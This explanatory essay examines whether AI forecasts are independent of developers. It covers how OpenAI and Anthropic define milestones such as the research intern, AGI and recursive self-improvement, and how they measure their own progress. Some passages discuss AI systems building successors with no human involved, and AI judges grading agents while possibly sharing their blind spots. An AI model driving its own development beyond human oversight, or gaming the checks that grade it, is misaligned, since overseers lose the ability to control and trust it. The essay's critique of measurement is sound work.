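# Independence of AI forecasting from AI developers

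## What makes an AI forecast independent

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a post of 6 September 2026, announced that the company had reached a goal it had set the previous autumn, an "automated research intern". OpenAI also wrote the definition, took the measurements and declared the result.

AI forecasting is the attempt to estimate what artificial intelligence will be able to do and when. AI developers have the best view of the subject, but they also have a financial interest in what people believe about it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in a November 2026 statement that outside observers and policymakers struggle to get a strong sense of how fast progress is speeding up because most of the research happens inside the leading companies (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). A forecast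 is independent if developers do not pay for it, supply its evidence, define the event it predicts, or decide what becomes public.

Developers are only one source of AI forecasts. Several nonprofits also publish trend data and models of the future. The reading list for the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* relies heavily on three of them: Epoch AI, which collects data on AI trends; METR, which tests what advanced AI systems can do; and the AI Futures Project, which models how soon AI might overtake people. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold gather predictions from anyone who registers and combine them into one figure. Expert surveys ask AI researchers when they expect particular milestones. Public panels are another source, and the best known is the International AI Safety Report, which is backed by 30 countries, the UN, the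 EU and the OECD. Its leaders, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* in 2025 that they were issuing an update within the year because a yearly report could not keep up.

The clients listed in Epoch AI's *Funders* include AI developers as well as the British government's science and technology department, the EU's AI Office, the investment firm Bridgewater, and an electricity research institute that wanted to know how much power AI training will need.

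Most forecasts rely on a few technical concepts. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets anyone compare AI models. Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, consists of very hard questions written by experts from more than 100 fields. Forecasters like benchmarks because they produce a simple number, though Bengio and colleagues warn that developers sometimes tune a model to a benchmark in ways that do not carry over to real work. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model, usually counted in arithmetic operations. It is a common but imperfect measure of progress, since much of the improvement in 2025 came without larger training runs. An AI agent is a system that plans, uses tools such as a web browser, and works towards a goal for long stretches without instructions at every step. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems developing their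 own more capable successors.

### Forecasts, targets, roadmaps and thresholds

News reports tend to run together four kinds of statement about the future of AI.

A forecast is an estimate of how likely a defined event is by a given date, or of when it will happen. Traders in Manifold's play-money market *When will the first general AI system be devised* at one point put the expected date in 2036.

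A target is a date by which a developer intends to reach a milestone. For example, OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

A roadmap is a published sequence of targets. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, laid one out in an October 2025 livestream, with targets of an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*).

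A safety threshold is a level of capability at which a developer commits to adding safeguards, whenever a model reaches it. In August 2026, OpenAI confined work on its model Astra to research environments with higher security because of early evidence that the model might have "critical" hacking abilities.

Unlike a forecast, a target carries no probability. A company may announce a date that it privately gives a one in three chance, because an ambitious date focuses staff and pleases investors, so missing the date reveals little about the company's judgement. The company can also help its target come true by moving people and computers onto the milestone, or by interpreting the milestone's wording generously. An outsider forecasting the same event can do neither. A developer that hits its targets has therefore shown that it can deliver what it planned, but not that it can forecast well.

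If someone gives an event a 70 per cent chance and it does not happen, the forecast may still have been good, so forecasters can only be judged on a long record. Telling a true rate of 70 per cent from one of 60 per cent takes about 180 separate questions at the error rates statisticians ordinarily accept. Large AI milestones are few, and most happen only once. Anyone who wants to grade AI forecasters therefore needs many smaller questions, each with an answer that both sides will accept.

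### Turning a claim into a question

Resolution criteria are rules, set in advance, that let anyone tell whether a forecast came true. The claim "AGI by 2028" has none. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical level at which automated systems "outperform humans on most tasks", as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* puts it. This definition doesn't specify which tasks, which humans or how many tasks count as "most". "By 2028" could also mean by the first day of the year or the last. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* gives "AGI" as its first example of an ambiguous term.

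Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend that question writers define every term, name an authoritative source for the answer, think through borderline cases, and provide a fallback in case the source disappears. The guidelines also borrow the "clairvoyance test" from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. A question passes if a clairvoyant could say definitively whether the event happened. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" would have trouble passing, since nobody has settled how to tell one sort of AI goal from another.

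Metaculus has a well-known question of its own on general AI, which the Manifold market copies. The question requires a single software system that meets a list of conditions, among them a two-hour Turing test, in which human judges converse with a machine and try to establish whether it is one. Borrowing that idea, one could rewrite "AGI by 2028" like this:

> Will a single AI system pass the following test before 00:00 UTC on 1 January 2029? At least twenty judges each spend two hours exchanging text, images and audio with the system and with a human, and try to tell which is which. The system passes if no more than 60 per cent of the judges correctly identify it as the AI. An organisation that takes no money from the developer must run the test and publish the full record. If nobody has run such a test by the deadline, the answer is No. The administrators of the forecasting platform settle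 any dispute.

The question of whether an AI will pass the Turing test has a definite answer, but it leaves out part of what people want to know about AGI. A system might pass and still be unable to do an accountant's job, and a No might mean only that nobody organised the test. Parallel Forecast lists "trivial pathways" and "spurious resolutions" among the ways a technical question can miss the uncertainty its author had in mind. For concepts too big for one question, Metaculus recommends asking several narrow ones. Instead of asking whether the United States will decline as a world power, one can ask about its rank by GDP, the dollar's share of foreign reserves and the size of the public debt. Similarly, a set of questions on AGI could cover the Turing test, unaided software work and a named list of office jobs. The answers may well disagree, which would also be informative.

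Ordinary words can also make a forecast hard to resolve. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would be selling cultured meat at under $100 a dish. By late 2021 it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as "regularly" selling something, and the bet needed an arbiter. A developer's phrase such as "well-defined research tasks" is probably open to similar doubt.

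On Metaculus, only the administrators may apply the criteria and resolve a question, and the person who wrote it takes no part in the decision. The platform also strongly discourages changes to the wording once forecasting has begun. These two rules keep the person who wrote a milestone from deciding whether it was reached, and they have few drawbacks. Metaculus also rejects questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the question is important enough to justify the effort. The drawback of this rule is that it favours questions about facts that someone already publishes, and in AI the publisher is often a developer.

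### Four ties to a developer

A forecast's independence is separate from its accuracy. An employee who can see a company's unreleased models may forecast better than any outsider, and a forecaster with no ties to a developer may forecast poorly. A tie gives the developer a way to influence the forecast, or leaves readers unable to tell whether the developer has done so.

Funding is the tie people look for first. It includes shares as well as grants and fees, because shareholders gain when investors expect rapid progress. Anthropic's conditions for its outside evaluators exclude people who hold stock in the developer or take its money, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Career prospects are also a tie, and are harder to police. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Barnes, complained of the "skyrocketing" pay at AI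 companies, with which METR has to compete for staff. A researcher who may want a job at one of those companies next year has a reason to stay on good terms with them, whoever pays their salary now.

Outside forecasters depend on AI developers for evidence because developers hold most of it. Developers know how their unreleased models score, how much compute each one took and how much work their staff delegate to agents. An outsider who sees only released products sees the state of the art some months late, and cannot easily tell a pause in progress from a pause in releases. A developer can shape an outsider's forecast without saying anything false, simply by choosing which figures to publish.

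Whoever defines a milestone partly determines its date, before anyone measures anything. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a system that could design and develop its own successor "fully autonomously". Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, allows "little human intervention". A laboratory in which AI does nearly everything while two or three people approve the plans would meet Kahn's definition but not Anthropic's, and the two dates could be years apart. The required success rate also affects the date. OpenAI's definition of a research intern mentions tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but doesn't specify how often the system must succeed.

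Of the ties between forecasters and developers, a developer's control over publication is the one readers are least likely to notice, because they don't see what was withheld. Some contracts between developers and the firms that test their models bar those firms from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic has since drawn up three levels of access for evaluators, which NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes. Only evaluators at the lowest level need approval to publish. Anthropic can require redactions from the others, but they may challenge these in public. Requiring approval can distort the public record even if every evaluator is honest. For example, if one group finds slow progress at a company, another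 finds fast progress, and the company consents to only one of the reports, the public won't see the conflicting evidence.

An organisation that takes no money from AI developers can still depend on them in other ways. METR has taken no funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations that employees of the leading ones make or direct. But it accepts free use of the companies' models, in large quantities, for its tests and its own engineering. When it examined Anthropic's rate of progress in 2026, it used data that Anthropic supplied, and Anthropic had the right to remove passages from the published report. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, McCandlish acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this makes the work harder for others to check. He said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. That may be true, but the report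 is still harder to check without them. METR's headline figure also used Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, as The Indian Express noted.

Epoch AI is less financially independent than METR, because it has worked under contract for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI and keeps part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. But before it takes on a project, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over whatever it can publish, and it commits to disclosing research sponsorship and data agreements with industry. Editorial independence is one of several factors it weighs, so readers still have to look at the terms of each project.

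An amateur forecaster on Metaculus may be quite independent of AI developers. She has no obligations to them, forecasts against a definition they did not write, and publishes her forecast without asking anyone's permission. But if the question depends on what a company's unreleased model can do, she still relies on the company's announcements.

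## How developers define the milestones they predict

OpenAI announced its roadmap about five months before it explained what the first milestone meant. Sam Altman presented the plan with chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and co-founder Wojciech Zaremba in a livestream on 28 October 2025, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (Altman, Pachocki and Zaremba, 2025). Altman thought it "plausible" that OpenAI would have "sort of an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "like a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028.

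Pachocki called the dates internal goals and said they might be quite wrong, and Altman recalled that OpenAI had "set goals and missed them miserably before". The Information nevertheless described a "very specific prediction". The dates were targets, and the forecast attached to them was imprecise because "plausible" could mean any probability from 20% to 90%.

The livestream gave few criteria for judging whether OpenAI had reached its milestones. Pachocki said the interns should "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by using a lot of computing power, and that the 2028 system should be capable of "autonomously delivering on larger research projects". He also measured models by how long a person would need to do the tasks they can do. He put the models of the day at about five hours but didn't say how many hours an intern had to reach. In a recap quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review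 Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, Altman called the 2028 system a "true automated AI researcher". He expected the intern to run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, but that number doesn't measure the quality of the research. A looser part of the roadmap had models making "small discoveries" in 2026 and medium or larger ones by 2028, though nobody explained how to judge a discovery's size.

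Pachocki gave more detail in March 2026. He said in a podcast interview that an intern differs from a full researcher in how long it can work autonomously and how specific its instructions have to be (The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*). He also told MIT Technology Review that the intern would be a system "you can delegate tasks to that would take a person a few days" (reported in The Decoder, *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*).

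### What counts as a research intern

When OpenAI claimed success in September 2026, it defined the intern as a system that can "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some "that would take a skilled researcher a few days".

A task is well defined if somebody has already decided what to do and how to recognise success. Pachocki said in the podcast that an intern could be given a specific idea for improving a model, or told to run an evaluation differently. He didn't expect that anyone could tell a system that year to "go solve alignment", the problem of getting AI to act as people intend. The definition therefore excludes choosing what to study and making a task well defined. Suppose a researcher wonders why a model reasons worse in Korean than in English. She spends two days narrowing the question to five experiments, and an agent runs them overnight. Under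 this definition, the agent has done an intern's work even though it relied on her two days of preparation.

Anthropic describes a similar distinction in terms of seniority. Its new employees get tasks that someone else has specified, such as repairing a broken export button. More experienced employees get a goal and find their own method, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next. OpenAI's definition clearly includes repairing the button and excludes deciding what to build. It may also include working toward a goal without a specified method, depending on how broadly one reads "well-defined".

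"Under human direction" sets no limit on how much help the system may have. A researcher who gives an instruction on Monday and collects the result on Thursday is directing the system, and so is one who corrects it every half hour. The difference matters in practice, because people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI examined. In March, Pachocki had named the time a system can work autonomously as one of the two things that separate an intern from a researcher, but the September definition doesn't include any such measure.

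The "few days" are the time a skilled person would need. The agent might finish in two hours or need a week of human prompting. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) pointed out that this part of the definition excludes projects that take months. In one respect, the bar is higher than the name suggests, because an intern might need two weeks for work that takes a skilled researcher a few days. But the word "including" lowers it, because the system has to be able to do only some tasks of that length, and the definition requires no particular success rate.

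OpenAI researcher Noam Brown used a different test at a conference in July 2026, when he told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. By that standard, OpenAI met its goal two months early. One employee's preference is weak evidence, but unlike the official definition, Brown's test compares the model with actual interns and sets a threshold ("most" tasks). Researchers could also easily turn it into a proper trial by giving interns and the model the same tasks and picking the better result without knowing whose it was.

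It was also unclear whether the public would be able to use the intern. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* took the goal to be a system for the wider population, and The Decoder reported in the spring that the intern would ship in September. OpenAI's definition doesn't include a public release. The company declared success based on its own measurements of how its researchers use agents, and outsiders can't repeat those measurements.

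### Did the definition come before the result?

OpenAI graded its own work, as Gear Live complained, but it does not appear to have invented the definition after seeing the result. Pachocki gave the "few days" criterion about six months before the claim of success, and his examples in the podcast already suggested the "well-defined" condition. One change in wording, from "person" in March to "skilled researcher" by September, made the goal harder.

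More importantly, OpenAI's September 2026 definition of the intern dropped the October 2025 requirement that it meaningfully accelerate the company's researchers. OpenAI addressed acceleration separately, writing that its figures were "consistent with the broader impression many of us have internally" that agents are speeding up research. Acceleration was the hardest of OpenAI's criteria to establish and probably the one outsiders cared about most. OpenAI fixed the length of the tasks in advance but never set a pass mark.

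### What would count in March 2028

During the livestream, Altman said it would be useful to name a date for an automated researcher and "define what that means". OpenAI has since described the goal in several ways.

| Date | The system OpenAI described for March 2028 | The part left to people |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | A "fully automated AI researcher" that delivers larger projects autonomously | None mentioned |
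| March 2026 | Many agents that together tackle hard problems in fields from mathematics to politics | "in charge and setting the goals" |
| June 2026 | AI systems that do "a significant fraction of our research" | Working "in tandem" with the AI |
| September 2026 | An automated researcher that advances deep learning and alignment | "human supervision" |

In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) presented the June version as an "internal belief" about what "may" be true by March 2028, which is weaker than a goal. They also wrote that automating everything "would be unfulfilling, and it would be dangerous". The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* interpreted this as a retreat from full autonomy and left open whether the reasons were technical or social.

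When AI does "a significant fraction" of the research depends on what one counts. In August 2026, OpenAI's agents were already working about three workdays for every human workday, so measured by hours of effort, the company had reached the milestone nineteen months early. Measured by decisions about which ideas to pursue, it had barely started, because people still made those decisions and high-level planning was a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

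The October 2025 description would be easier to test. Outsiders could choose twenty projects that had each taken OpenAI's researchers about three months, give the system only the goal of each, and forbid anyone to help. The system would pass if judges who didn't know who had done which work found its results at least as good as the researchers' in half the cases. These numbers are arbitrary, but someone has to choose them before the deadline for the result to mean much. Neither the June post nor the September post includes a test like this.

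### Three definitions of AGI

OpenAI chose the automated researcher as a milestone partly to avoid the term "AGI", which Altman called "hugely overloaded" in the livestream. The company's April 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition has the same gaps as looser ones, and it also leaves open whether to weight kinds of work by wages or by hours.

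Under a deal dating from 2019, Microsoft invested in OpenAI and received commercial rights to its technology, which would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. The software developer Simon Willison traces the history of this clause through the two companies' published statements in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too vague for such a contract. In December 2024 The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement between the companies, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

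A profit threshold measures something different from "most economically valuable work", because profit depends on prices, costs and competitors as well as on what a system can do. A company might earn $100 billion by putting advertisements in a mediocre chatbot used by billions of people, while a company whose system was better than people at nearly every job might earn little if three rivals sold the same thing at cost. The threshold is also less definite than it looks. The reported condition concerned the *ability* to generate profit, so the parties could still have argued about whether it was met before any money came in.

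In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rated AI systems by performance and by generality, meaning the range of tasks they can handle. An "emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" system reaches at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults, a "virtuoso" system reaches at least the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A general system has to reach its level across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The researchers classed the 2023 version of ChatGPT as emerging AGI, so on their scale a weak form of AGI already existed, and the open question was when systems would reach the higher levels.

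DeepMind's levels are better suited to forecasting than a single threshold because a forecaster can give a date for each. They also separate ability from autonomy, which the charter combines. A system that needs a person's approval for every action could be an expert AGI on DeepMind's scale but fail the charter's test of being "highly autonomous". However, the paper didn't supply the list of tasks or the sample of skilled adults needed to measure percentiles, so anyone who wants to resolve a forecast has to supply both.

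### The expert panel and what became of it

The AGI clause gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and regain control of its technology, and gave Microsoft a reason to delay the declaration, as *OpenAI has an AGI problem* explains. In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025).

The panel's approval would have ended OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft and Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft would also have lost its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise ran until 2030. Its rights to the models and products would have lasted until 2032 with or without the panel's approval.

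The panel would have taken the final decision away from the developer, which is rare in this field. However, it could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI, so it could have rejected a premature declaration but could not have found on its own initiative that AGI had arrived. The announcement left out who would sit on the panel, who would appoint them and what definition they would apply. In February 2026 the companies stated jointly that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, but they did not state what the definition was.

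Two months later the panel lost most of its purpose. Under an amended agreement of 27 April 2026, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030. The payments are capped and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) agreed that the "until AGI" condition was gone. The news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* more cautiously called the phrase about technology progress "an apparent reference" to the clause.

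The caution is reasonable, because the April announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. But most of what the panel's approval would have changed no longer depends on it. The payments now have a fixed end date, and the exclusivity is over. Only Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods is left, and the April announcement doesn't mention it. The panel may still formally exist for that purpose, but a verdict on AGI would no longer affect the large sums that made the companies want a third party to judge it.

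### Recursive self-improvement

After the AGI clause no longer applied, OpenAI began to write about recursive self-improvement (RSI) instead of AGI. Willison (2026) called RSI "their new AGI" and noted that OpenAI's September post never spells out the abbreviation. The post refers to "RSI", "rapid RSI" and "full RSI" without defining any of them. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay published the same day, comes closest to defining RSI when it predicts that AI systems will "increasingly drive their own development". That description makes RSI a matter of degree, which is consistent with the September post's description of OpenAI's "progress toward RSI in recent months".

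Anthropic treats recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a threshold, since its definition requires full autonomy. It separately describes a future in which AI does most of the development while people "continue to set research directions and judge results". Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark uses a stricter definition than the company. He means a system that can train a *more powerful* successor with no human involved, and he puts the odds at about 60 per cent by the end of 2028 and 30 per cent by 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*.

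The same events can count as RSI under one definition and not under another. Suppose that in 2028 a company's model, A, builds its successor, B. One employee writes a page at the start about which abilities B most needs, and judges the results at the end. A does everything in between, including gathering the data, designing and running the experiments, writing the training code and fixing it when it crashes. B then beats A on every test the company has. A has clearly driven its own development, so RSI as Pachocki describes it is well under way. By Clark's definition it hasn't happened, because a person was involved. Anthropic would presumably place the company in its other future, where people still choose the direction.

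If A designs and develops B without the employee's help, and B is no more capable than A but costs a tenth as much to run, Anthropic's definition is met because A has built its successor without help. Clark's definition isn't met, because B is no more powerful than A.

Anthropic's definition is also difficult to apply because it concerns what a system is *capable* of. In the first version of the story, A might have done just as well without the employee's page. The only way to find out would be to run the project again with nobody in charge, which a careful company might refuse to do, so a system could reach the milestone without anyone knowing.

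Herbie Bradley, an AI researcher who replied to Clark, expects models to take over junior research work but not "research taste and creativity" or building a long-term research agenda. If he is right, the event Clark predicts could be a long way off even though OpenAI already has its intern and keeps reporting progress towards RSI every few months. A reader who saw only the headlines might think one of the two companies was badly wrong.

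Definitions could soon matter for the law as well. OpenAI wants governments to require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. OpenAI did not define the term, so legislators who took up the idea would have to define it themselves or let each company choose which milestone to report on.

### The developers' reply

OpenAI responds to complaints about shifting definitions by saying that the subject is new. It calls its measurements preliminary and says it will change how it reports as its techniques and understanding improve. In the livestream, Pachocki explained that people at OpenAI once imagined AGI as a single point with a before and an after. Then computers mastered chess, Go, ordinary language and mathematics problems. Each had looked like an obvious milestone on the way to AGI, but none turned out to be the point where everything changed.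 He now thinks of such milestones as rough signs of how many years remain. Altman concluded that a concrete goal with a date is more useful than trying "to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI".

Altman is right that AGI is a vague term. OpenAI and Microsoft, with good lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, tried to make a contract depend on it. They used first a profit figure and later a panel to determine whether AGI had been reached, but eventually made the payments independent of it. The "research intern" milestone is also vague, but people can at least argue about particular words in its definition and what evidence would satisfy them.

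The defence of changing definitions is weaker. Better understanding is a good reason to add a new definition, but not to drop the old one. Medical researchers can also be tempted to change what they measure, and many journals won't publish a clinical trial unless the researchers registered its main outcome before enrolling the first patient. If they later think of a better measure, they may add it, but they are still expected to report the original. In September 2026 OpenAI could likewise have reported on both versions of its goal, the one about tasks that take a few days and the one about meaningfully accelerating its researchers.

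The 2028 goal is harder to judge because OpenAI has given a safety reason for keeping people involved. No company should have to hand its research over to a machine to meet an earlier goal. But the new description is also easier to satisfy, and outsiders can't tell how much this influenced the change. OpenAI could remove the doubt in March 2028 by reporting separately what the system can do alone in a controlled test and how much of its own research the company has chosen to let the system do.

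## How developers measure their own progress

OpenAI and Anthropic published many measurements of their progress during 2026, including those behind OpenAI's research intern claim. Some count research inputs, such as the hours agents run and the tokens they use (a token is a short piece of text that a model reads or writes). Others count outputs, mainly code and experiments. The companies also estimate how often agents finish the tasks staff give them, ask staff how much more they get done, and score the finished models.

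The reported gains are smaller for measures that track AI progress more directly. Between May and October 2026, the hours that OpenAI's agents ran per researcher grew elevenfold. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and its research staff guessed that AI had multiplied their output by four. OpenAI's index of model capability was rising about 17 per cent faster than the rate Epoch AI had measured for leading models. These figures come from two companies and cover different periods, so the comparison is rough. Still, the growth in agent hours is a poor guide to how fast AI is improving.

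### Tokens and agent hours

Inputs are the easiest thing for a company to measure because its servers log every token. OpenAI reported that in mid-August its median researcher used more than $600 worth of tokens a day, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 each. By October, it reported, the median was $2,400 and the top tenth used at least $23,000 each. Both reports use the prices that outside customers pay, so the figures measure how much researchers use the agents, not what OpenAI spends on them.

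OpenAI also measures the running time of its research agents in workdays, counting every eight hours as one, and compares the total with the workdays of its human staff. The agents' total was below the humans' before June 2026, but by mid-August it was 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. In October each researcher ran 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Calendar days include weekends and human workdays mostly don't, so the two figures don't give the exact growth in use between August and October.

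Eight hours that an agent spends retrying a broken command add as much to this total as eight hours spent finding a serious bug. If a new model does the same job in half the time, the total falls. The average also depends a lot on a few heavy users. By mid-October, more than a tenth of OpenAI's researchers had at least 16 agents running at once, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

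Figures on token use are easily mistaken for measures of results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work Hours Everyday Than Human Researchers* reported that "output for the typical research employee" had risen 124-fold since December. The remark follows figures on token use, so it presumably refers to the tokens that agents produced for that employee, and nobody at OpenAI has suggested that its researchers get 124 times as much done.

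Input figures show how much researchers have come to rely on agents. They may also be weak evidence that the agents are useful, since people tend to stop using tools that waste their time. But OpenAI's researchers don't pay for their own tokens, so they have little reason to stop adding agents when another one is no longer worth its cost.

### Code and experiments

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90 per cent or more, which also counts scripts and experimental code. The 80 per cent figure may be an underestimate, because the software that attributes lines to Claude misses some, and automatic generators write part of the rest of the code.

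The share of code typed by AI may not matter much to the pace of research. If a programmer spends a fifth of her day typing and the rest working out what to type, an agent that does all the typing makes her only 1.25 times as fast.

Anthropic also counts how much code each engineer merges. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines measure quantity, not quality. Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic had never thought those errors worth four years of an engineer's time, so the fixes were probably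 worth much less to it than four years of its engineers' usual work.

OpenAI also counts experiments. In August 2026, the number per active experimenter was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI acknowledged that its computing power had also grown a lot in that time. Researchers with more chips run more experiments whether or not they have agents.

The number of requests for help that OpenAI's researchers post may be among the company's more trustworthy measures of progress, though it looks less impressive than others. Requests have been falling on one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI doesn't think the questions have moved to another channel run by people. One team has also stopped holding office hours for stuck colleagues. These changes show only that agents are good at troubleshooting, but the measure would be hard to inflate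 because researchers don't hold back questions to improve a statistic.

### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI estimates how often agents do what people wanted, which hours and lines of code don't measure. It uses an AI classifier to review researchers' sessions with agents and judge whether each task succeeded, and groups the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken. OpenAI reported in September that success rates had generally risen between January and July, but that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had still needed human intervention.

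The November report gave the rates at which agents completed tasks on their own. For tasks of two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI described the results as "jagged", because agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one. They succeeded in 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

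These differences make the overall rate hard to interpret, because researchers decide which tasks to delegate. Suppose a fifth of the delegated tasks are monitoring, where agents succeed 79 per cent of the time, and the rest are work on serving code, where they succeed 25 per cent of the time. The overall success rate is then about 36 per cent. If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise the share of monitoring to a half, the overall rate rises to 52 per cent even if the agents haven't improved. The overall rate can also understate improvement, if researchers respond to better agents by giving them harder work. OpenAI warned that changes in what its staff delegate may explain part of the rise, but it's unclear how much.

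The September charts also left out every task whose outcome the classifier labelled uncertain. If 30 tasks in 100 clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 40 are unclear, the published success rate is 50 per cent, although the true rate could be anything from 30 to 70 per cent. Unclear outcomes are probably more common in research than in routine programming, so the omission matters most for research, which is the work people most want to know about.

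OpenAI's figures are compatible with its claim to have a research intern, but they don't establish it. The definition mentions tasks of a few days, whereas the longest tasks in the headline figures take one day at most. In October, doubling the length of a task cut the unaided success rate from 46 to 35 per cent. As a very rough extrapolation, if two more doublings each cut the rate by the same proportion, agents would complete about 20 per cent of tasks lasting 16 to 32 hours unaided. An employer might find that rate too low for an intern, but the definition sets no pass mark, and it allows for human direction, which would raise the rate. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing results for tasks of two to four days, with and without help.

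Anthropic reports much higher success rates than OpenAI, but the two companies use different tasks and criteria, so the rates aren't evidence that its agents are better. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded 76 per cent of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic counts a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction.

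At Anthropic, another copy of Claude judges each session. An AI judge can read far more sessions than people could, but it may share the blind spots of the agent it grades. It also can't count a bug that appears two weeks later, or tell a satisfied user from one who gave up without complaining. A developer could reduce these doubts by having people grade a random sample of the sessions and publishing how often they disagreed with the AI.

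A fixed test avoids the problem of changing tasks. Anthropic gives each model it releases the code for training a small AI system and asks the model to make that code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times. Anthropic cautions that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so one can infer little about real training runs from the figure of 52. The improvement from 3 to 52 is more informative because both models started from the same code.

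Choosing what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic selected 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, gave Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 per cent for the best model in November 2025. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20 per cent of the time. The first test therefore shows that newer models are better than older ones at spotting a bad step, but the second shows that researchers at their best still choose better than the models do.

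Outsiders have tried a different approach. For *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team led from Princeton took the research questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but abandoned them on the basis of poor data, and they left more than half their budget for model use unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. The result doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, which covers only well-defined tasks.

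### The share of research that AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its research AI is doing. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated its own work using internal records such as Slack messages. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

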